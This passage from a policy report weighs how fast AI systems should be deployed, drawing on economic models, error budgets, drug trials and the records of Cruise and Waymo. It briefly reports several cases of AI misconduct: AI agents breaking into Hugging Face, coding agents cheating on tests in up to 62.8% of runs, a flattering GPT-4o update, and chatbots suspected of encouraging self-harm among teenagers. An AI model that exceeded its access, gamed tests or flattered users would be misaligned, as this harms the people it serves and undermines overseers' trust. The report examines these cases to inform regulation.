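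The theorems depend on several assumptions that real cases may not meet. Companies can withdraw a chatbot that runs on their own servers, at least until people depend on it, and this weakens the reason for keeping deployment low. The model assumes that the developer knows everything the regulator knows, but OpenAI detected what its agents had done to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. The model also assumes a single developer, whose scale the regulator can observe and limit.

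A drawback of this guarantee is that a developer with excellent private evidence that its system is safe must still wait, because the limit rises only with what the regulator itself learns. Another rule might do better on average if the regulator had a fairly good idea of what developers know. The worst-case approach makes most sense when the regulator has little idea what they know and a mistake would be hard to undo.

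### What delay costs

The most direct harm from delay is that people go without the technology's benefits. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the new technology produces 13% more than the old one after 20 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and 43% more if it improves by 3.8%. Yet about 95% of sectors should still be waiting to adopt it then. Society would give up a lot of output to avoid damage that will probably never occur, which makes sense only if the damage would be as large and lasting as the example assumes.

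Delay also has less visible drawbacks. Some harms and benefits appear only when a technology is in use, so delaying its use also delays their discovery. Even the prospect of regulation can discourage inventors. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

Delay can even add risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University (not Joshua Gans), models the final stretch of AI development. Some of the danger comes from jumping to a stronger AI system, and some from keeping a dangerous one in operation. Slowing down prolongs the second kind, so it is worthwhile only if safety research reduces the danger fast enough in the meantime.

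Nobody knows how fast safety research will reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, such as the 1% that the AI Futures Project has proposed. Without protective knowledge, the risk from the last model in the paper's example would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take about two years if each halving took four months, and almost six years if each took a year. A fixed delay of two years would be enough in the first case but far too short in the second.

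### The case for gradual public release

AI developers often argue that releasing models step by step, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, is safer than developing them in private and releasing them late. In a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, Sam Altman acknowledged serious risks but said that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn."

Part of the argument is that society needs experience with AI to adapt to it. Teachers can't redesign exams for chatbots they have never seen, and banks are unlikely to stop trusting a customer's voice until they know software can imitate it. Each release also gives lawmakers something concrete to study. The other part is that regular releases avoid sudden jumps. If a company kept its models to itself for three years and then released the latest, people would have to adjust to three years of progress at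 once.

Public release also shows how far a company has progressed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two rival companies that find it harder to hold back when each can hide its progress until deployment. A company can then build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly.

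These are good arguments against long secrecy, but they don't show that each release should reach everyone at once. OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o was a small step in capability, yet within about a day it was available in a product with 500 million weekly users. In the economic models, a release is gradual only if exposure grows gradually as well as capability. Practice helps only if people have time to adapt before the next release. Developers earn money from releases, so they are poorly placed to judge how much time others need.

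A company can learn from real use without a general release. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its model Claude Mythos to gather information about risks before wider deployment. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their model, many people considered such voluntary restraint implausible. A company still learns only what it measures during a limited release. In its trial of the faulty GPT-4o update, OpenAI measured whether users liked the answers.

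### When competition sets the pace

A company may know that a slower pace would be better but not slow down because it fears losing customers to a rival. In that case, the pace is weak evidence of what anyone has learned.

Li Gan tries to measure the effect of competition with a model in which three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If they followed a common rule that served their own joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

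To explain the difference, Gan compares how much a month of delay would reduce the risk with the smallest reduction for which companies would accept the delay. At racing speed, one more month would reduce the *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, by 0.083. If a company's only reasons to refuse were impatience and not bearing all of the risk, it would accept the delay for a reduction of at least 0.0075. Gan attributes the gap between the two figures to competition for commercial leadership.

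This is an illustration rather than a measurement. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. Anything else that makes them hurry, such as overconfidence, therefore counts as competition. Competition's share of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule also varies. It is 65% when Gan averages over the order in which he removes the two causes from the model, and only 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

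Gan's conclusion about restraint is more plausible than any of his particular numbers. When one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so a common rule achieves much more than one company acting alone. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, the accord can reduce risk through better safety work, but it doesn't slow the race.

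Competition doesn't always lead to a race, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both companies' profits, and the danger rises as their technology moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because each company has too much to lose. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies don't have to wait as long.

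These two models concern development, but the same problem arises in deployment. A bank may rush out an AI adviser because other banks have one, even if all of them would prefer another year of testing. A speed limit on only one bank would mainly send its customers to other banks, so the result for a single developer applies to deployment only if the limit covers competitors too.

### The missing numbers

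Regulators can't use any of these models to estimate how much damage AI might do. Acemoglu and Lensman set their 20% chance of disaster by doubling AI experts' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe, which was roughly 10%. They assume that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors would be stuck. They acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about such values. In their slower-growth case, a sector at the bottom of the damage range should switch after about 18 years and one at the top after about 43.

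Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit protects society even when the regulator is uncertain about the developer. But the regulator still has to judge how much harm a bad technology would do in order to set the limit, and the limit doesn't protect against errors in that judgment. They leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they also wrote that the 2023 call for a pause in training the most powerful models looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm.

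If someone counts past incidents properly, the records can help measure familiar harms, such as wrong medication lists, but they can't show how much damage an unprecedented disaster would do. Some harms, including damage to democracy and loss of life, are also hard to express as a multiple of output. Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's model both assume that people care only about the average result, but a society that especially fears catastrophe would choose a slower pace.

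In the two-period example, the best release depends heavily on the missing figure, the annual damage. If the damage is $640 million a year, the regulator should release the system to everyone if it can be withdrawn and to half of society if it can't. Whether or not the system can be withdrawn, the regulator should release it to everyone if the damage is $320 million and to nobody if it is $1,280 million.

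## Indicators and criteria for judging the pace

Regulators can tie the pace of AI deployment to evidence without knowing how much damage AI might do. Software engineers, drug regulators and traffic authorities face similar uncertainty, and they decide in advance which results allow a product to spread further and which stop it.

### Error budgets and staged release

An *error budget* is the amount of failure that a company allows a service in a given period. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* calculates it as 1 minus the reliability target. A service with a 99.9% target therefore has a budget of 0.1%, which is 43 minutes of failure in 30 days or 1,000 failures per million requests. While some of the budget is left, developers may release new features. Once they have used it up, they may release only urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. The policy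 restricts releases because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

Developers slow down after a bad month and can speed up after a quiet one, so nobody has to forecast how risky the next release will be. Some companies also have a financial reason to respect the limit. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* explains that the company, which hosts other firms' code, promises a level of availability in its contracts and may lose money if it falls short.

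Releasing a new version in stages makes the budget last longer. Suppose a faulty version fails every request for an hour before engineers withdraw it. If all users have it, that hour uses more than the month's budget, but if only 1% have it, the hour uses as much of the budget as 36 seconds of complete failure. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a text on Google's methods for running reliable services, presents staged releases as a way to launch faster, because they leave developers more of the budget to take risks with.

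An error budget covers only the failures that someone counts. The flattering version of GPT-4o answered promptly, so its worst answers would have counted as successes under an ordinary availability budget. To set an error budget for quality, an organisation needs people to check a sample of the system's output. The hospitals in the earlier example, which check 100 medication lists a day, could decide not to extend the system to new wards after any month with more than two errors. At one error per 1,000 lists, they would find three in an average month, so the rule would stop expansion after more than half of months.

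### Software teams that use AI

DORA, a Google research programme, studies how well teams release software. It calls the share of releases that need immediate repair the *change fail rate*, and the time a team takes to recover from such a release the *failed deployment recovery time*. These are close to a fault rate and a correction time, but they cover only failures that a team notices soon after a release. RedMonk (2025) explains that DORA counted recovery time as a measure of stability until 2024 and has since counted it as one of speed, so older and newer stability scores aren't comparable.

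Teams that use more AI seem to produce more software and have less stable releases. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) reports this pattern from a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90% of whom used AI at work. A year earlier, more AI use had not gone with more output. Harvey and DeBellis think AI produces changes faster than weak testing and slow feedback can handle. That is plausible, but the survey shows only a correlation, and teams under pressure to deliver might both adopt AI and make more mistakes.

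Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts that most organisations will go through a temporary dip in productivity and stability, partly because developers have to review so much generated code. It recommends the change fail rate as an early warning. According to InfoQ (2026), the report's sample calculation assumes that this rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, and puts the cost in downtime at $344,000. Failures also grow with the number of releases, so a team that goes from 100 releases a month at a 5% rate to 200 at 6% goes from 5 failures a month to 12.

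DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports that many organisations' change fail rates now move up or down by as much as 3 percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. DX thinks AI amplified these swings but didn't create them. An average across companies would hide them, so each company has to watch its own rate.

### Drug trials

Before a company can sell a new drug, it normally has to test it on people in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and which side effects are common. In phase 3, several hundred to several thousand patients receive either the drug or a comparison treatment. The regulator then decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

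Even phase 3 trials miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 people who take a drug has a particular reaction, the 3/n bound shows only that the reaction probably affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Doctors and companies therefore keep reporting side effects after approval, and regulators can demand further studies, add warnings or withdraw the drug.

Individual reports are a poor way to detect a side effect that is also a common illness. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many people who take painkillers are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug when a patient had one. The trial revealed the risk because it had a comparison group. For the same reason, a longer list of incidents won't show whether companion chatbots make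 teenagers more likely to harm themselves.

Trial phases fit AI imperfectly because models keep changing after release, but a hospital could repeat a short trial after each major update. Some AI companies have written their own versions of such rules. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Most of these commitments are voluntary, whereas a drug company cannot skip phase 3 because a competitor is ahead.

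### Cruise and Waymo

Regulators can control how many driverless cars operate, where they drive and on which types of road. In 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to run 300 driverless cars in San Francisco. It halved that number in August after one of them hit a fire engine (NACS, *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco*, 2023). On 2 October a Cruise car dragged a hit-and-run victim 20 feet (Silicon Republic, *California suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit over safety risks*, 2023). The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

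The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several grounds for the suspension, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that the company had failed to disclose full details of a collision. A regulator that ties a company's growth to its safety record gives the company a reason to hide safety problems, so the regulator also needs to penalize hiding them.

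Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has expanded much further. Its cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver by June 2025, according to Understanding AI, and 127 million by September, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). The total passed 220 million in March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and reached 271 million in June. The cars therefore drove about 31 million miles in the third quarter of 2025 and 51 million in the second quarter of 2026, so quarterly mileage was doubling about once a year. These figures cover five metropolitan areas, but Waymo now operates in 15, so its total mileage has probably grown faster.

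The crash rate has stayed low during this expansion. On its safety page, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo has an interest in these figures, but it bases them on crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so that others can check the results. The most debatable step is an adjustment for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6, still nearly four times Waymo's. Deaths are harder to compare because a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so 271 million miles are too few for a firm conclusion.

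The human figures leave out freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), then resumed freeway rides in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

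The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the incidents in construction zones. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, but its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. Because Waymo had added freeways as a separate stage, the DMV could ban freeway driving without shutting down the rest of the service. Waymo also enters new cities in stages. In September it was gradually opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

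### Six indicators

These rules suggest a test for other uses of AI. The version below is this report's own synthesis. No regulator uses it in this form, and the cut-off values are proposals. It can judge only one use at a time, such as robotaxis on city streets or a hospital's letter-writing tool.

| Indicator | Formula or count | Data source | Reassuring | Alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction time against doubling time | L/d, both in months | Recalls, court records and incident reports for L; usage logs or surveys for d | Below 1 | 4 or more |
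| Serious incidents per use | Serious incidents ÷ uses, miles or person-months | Compulsory incident reports; usage logs | Clearly below the rate of whatever the AI replaces | Above that rate, or rising as use grows |
| Share of high-stakes use | High-stakes uses ÷ all uses | Samples of logs; surveys of professionals | Stable, or rising along with the share that people check | Rising while people check less |
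| Share of deployments that skip review | Deployments without a completed review ÷ all deployments | Internal audits; network scans for unlisted tools | Under 5%, none of them high-stakes | Over 20%, or any high-stakes deployment |
| Reversibility | Hours from the decision to stop until use ends, and the share of work that can then continue | Shutdown drills; staffing records | Under a day with most work continuing, in a recent drill | No drill, or copies that nobody can recall |
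| Dependence on a few models | Sum of the squared shares of use held by each model | Supplier lists; cloud bills | Below 0.25, with a tested backup | Above 0.5, with no backup |

Anyone can make *L/d* look better by choosing an early date for when a fault was corrected. Waymo's construction zone fault would have a correction time of about two months if the June recall had fixed it, but the cars made the same kind of mistake in November, so the correction time is at least seven months. Average correction times are also too low when they include only corrected faults, because the slowest cases are still open. Analysts should include open faults at their present age. They should also look at the number of users, because *L/d* falls towards zero when growth stops, even if half a billion people use the product.

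The doubling time can also be wrong. The surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab collects count the number of users, not how much each one uses AI, so for agents they would make the doubling time far too long.

The *rate of serious incidents* can fall while more people get hurt. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, although its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The rate is the better guide when robotaxi rides replace rides with human drivers, but injuries on rides that people would not otherwise have taken add to the total.

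A company can also lower the rate by adding easy or pointless uses to the denominator. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If half of its miles were empty everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is twice the published rate but still about a third of the human rate. Where reporting is voluntary, the numerator is unreliable too, because a company that reports more honestly looks more dangerous.

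The *share of high-stakes use* has a similar weakness. If the share falls from 2% to 1% while total use quadruples, the number of high-stakes uses doubles. The share also depends on the definition of high-stakes use, since a classifier built to detect medical diagnoses would miss discharge instructions, and a company that wants a low figure can choose a narrow definition. All robotaxi rides are high-stakes, so for robotaxis this indicator only shows that the other five indicators should have strict limits.

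An organisation can calculate the *share of deployments that skip review* only if it knows about every deployment, and a quarter of the large companies in EY's September survey couldn't detect unauthorised agents. The easiest way to game this indicator is to approve everything, so an auditor should ask how many reviews led to a change or a refusal. If none did in a year, the reviewers are probably approving deployments without examining them.

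Companies can easily overstate *reversibility* because they tend to consider only whether they can switch a system off. A hospital that has let its typists go can turn off its letter-writing tool in a minute, but it then has no one to type its letters. The indicator therefore also covers what work can continue without the system, and a drill is better evidence of this than an executive's assurance. Switching a system off also doesn't repair the harm it has already done.

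To measure *dependence on a few models*, an assessor can square each model's share of the work and add the results, which gives large shares more weight. Four models with equal shares score 0.25, two score 0.5 and a single model scores 1. If three models handle 60%, 30% and 10% of the work, the score is 0.46. Counting by product name can make the score too low, since ten suppliers may all resell the same model. Models from different companies can also share weaknesses, which the score does not measure.

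### Three uses compared

The table applies the test to Waymo's robotaxis, companion chatbots and coding agents in firms. It uses the latest available figures, some of which are rough.

| Indicator | Robotaxis | Companion chatbots | Coding agents in firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/d | About 0.6 and rising for construction zones | Unknown: L was about two years for minors, but d is unknown | Near 0 for a crash repaired in hours; about 3 for a flaw that takes six months |
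| Serious incidents per use | Far below human drivers on streets; unknown on freeways | Unknown | Unknown in real work; cheating in tests ranges from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |
| Share of high-stakes use | 100% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Share that skips review | No service without a permit in California; outside review of software updates unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reversibility | High for the service, none for injuries | High for access, none for deaths | High for code with saved versions, low for deleted or leaked data |
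| Dependence on a few models | High within each company's fleet | Unknown | Unknown outside each firm |

Waymo's expansion on city streets looks justified. All of its rides are high-stakes, but its injury rate is far below that of human drivers, the authorities can stop it within days, and people can still get around without it. Its return to freeways in July was too early, because the repair had not worked. The L/d value of 0.6 is less reassuring than it would normally be, because it uses the doubling time for all of Waymo's miles. Waymo's published totals don't separate freeway miles. Waymo's dependence on one system also deserves attention, because a faulty update could affect thousands of cars on the same day. CBS News notes that its cars have shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

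For companion chatbots, most of the cells are empty. What is known about minors is bad enough to conclude that deployment was too fast. Companies let teenagers use the chatbots for years before they had good ways to notice harm, the suspected harm included deaths, and the remedy was available from the start. For adults, the evidence doesn't support a verdict either way. With a two-year correction time, L/d would be 2 if use doubled every year and 4 if it doubled every six months, and the companies know which is closer.

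No single verdict fits all coding agents because firms use them so differently. An agent that writes code for an internal website, behind automated tests and with every version saved, can spread quickly without much danger because most of its mistakes show up at once and the team can restore an earlier version. An agent that can change a hospital's live patient records should spread much more slowly, even if it runs on the same model. The unknown cells are less of a problem for coding agents because a firm can fill in most of them from its own records. If a firm's change fail rate is rising along with its number of releases, the firm should slow down until its tests catch up.

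### Why one verdict on AI misleads

An overall rate of serious harm from AI would mostly reflect its most common uses, which are seldom the most dangerous. Suppose people use AI a billion times a week. In 990 million of those uses, they write emails or do homework, and one use in 100 million leads to serious harm. In the other 10 million, they ask a chatbot for help in a crisis, and one use in 100,000 leads to serious harm. There would be about 10 serious incidents in the first group and 100 in the second, or about one in every 9 million uses overall.

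If emails and homework double while everything else stays the same, the number of serious incidents rises from 110 to 120, but the overall rate falls by about 45%, to one in 17 million uses. Someone could conclude from that rate that AI had become almost twice as safe, although the risk in each type of use had not changed and more people had been harmed. Someone could also overstate the risk of homework help by judging it by the incident rate in crisis conversations.

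The same problem arises within a single product, as Waymo's record on streets and freeways shows. A regulator judging Waymo as a whole would have to either tolerate the freeway fault or take safer-than-human cars off the streets. How finely to divide the uses depends partly on practical concerns. Each category needs enough uses for a meaningful rate, and a company could always escape a bad result by proposing another subdivision.

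### Who has to prove what

Half of the 18 cells in the table are essentially unknown, so the verdict often depends on who has to supply the evidence. Under the *precautionary principle*, those who want to spread a product that could do serious or irreversible harm should first show that it is safe. Drug law works this way. San Francisco wanted a similar rule for driverless cars and asked the California Public Utilities Commission to make them meet safety requirements before authorising their expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The commission allowed unlimited expansion without such requirements, and the DMV had to suspend Cruise in October 2023.

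In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions based on expected harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm, especially when milder measures are available. They cite the US government's past attempt to restrict encryption software for fear that it would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

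Delaying deployment as a precaution can lead to avoidable injuries, as Waymo's figures show. At its mileage in the second quarter of 2026, human drivers covering the same distance would have over 600 more injury crashes a year than Waymo's cars. If half of Waymo's miles are driven empty and so replace no human driving, the cars prevent about 250 injury crashes a year. A city that kept them out for a year would have missed its share of that reduction in crashes.

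It can also be impossible to prove that a system is safe before deploying it widely. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, a new robotaxi company would need to drive about 14 million miles without one (3 divided by the human rate of 0.21 per million miles). That would take almost three years with 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, and less than four months with 1,000 cars. If the regulator allowed only a handful of cars until the company had proof, the company would never get it. The regulator could use less serious crashes as an early sign, since these are common enough to compare after a million miles or so.

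Kapoor and Narayanan are mainly concerned with limits on releasing models that criminals might misuse, and they object that such limits burden companies for what other people do. Their objection is weaker when a company's own product causes the harm, as with Cruise's collision and Character.AI's chatbots, because the company designed the product, profits from it and holds the records. Critics can't prove how often a chatbot encourages self-harm if only the company can read the conversations.

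It therefore makes sense to separate the duty to provide data from the duty to prove safety. The company that deploys a high-stakes system should always have to provide the data, because nobody else can. If missing data counted in its favour, it would have a reason not to collect any. Who has to prove their case should depend on the stakes and on whether the system can be withdrawn. For an email assistant that anyone can switch off, critics should have to show harm before a government steps in. For a system that could kill people or that nobody can withdraw, the company should have to show that the last expansion went well before it begins the next.

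Under this rule, as under Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, missing evidence would usually stop growth without ending existing use. The rule could protect established firms from competitors, because large companies can afford to collect and report data more easily than small ones. That is a good reason to confine it to high-stakes uses. The rule also does little about open-weight models, whose developers have no such data to report.

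### Where a threshold is a value judgement

Choosing a threshold requires judgment, because calculations only show what a given threshold means. At an L/d of 1, for example, growth adds 44% to the exposure before a correction. Whether that increase is tolerable depends on whether the exposure leads to late parcels or to wrong doses. A company likewise chooses a 99.9% reliability target by weighing its customers' patience against the cost of doing better.

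Evaluators can compare robotaxis with the average human driver or with a careful one. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Someone who thinks a company should meet the standard of a careful driver would demand a lower crash rate than someone who only wants fewer injuries than today.

Who gets hurt also matters. In Waymo's data, injury crashes are down by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. A different robotaxi might halve total injuries but double those among cyclists. Crash rates can't settle whether a city should accept that trade-off, particularly since the cyclists did not choose to use the robotaxi.

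The DMV made a value judgement when it closed the freeways to Waymo after incidents in which nobody was reported hurt. Construction workers stand in those closed lanes, and the department wasn't willing to wait until a car hit one. Someone who put more weight on the lost rides could have looked at the same incidents and given Waymo another month to repair the fault. The choice is harder for companion chatbots, where a rule that protects a few teenagers from grave harm might take comfort away from many lonely people. Better data would show how many people are in each group, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much comfort to give up to prevent one death.
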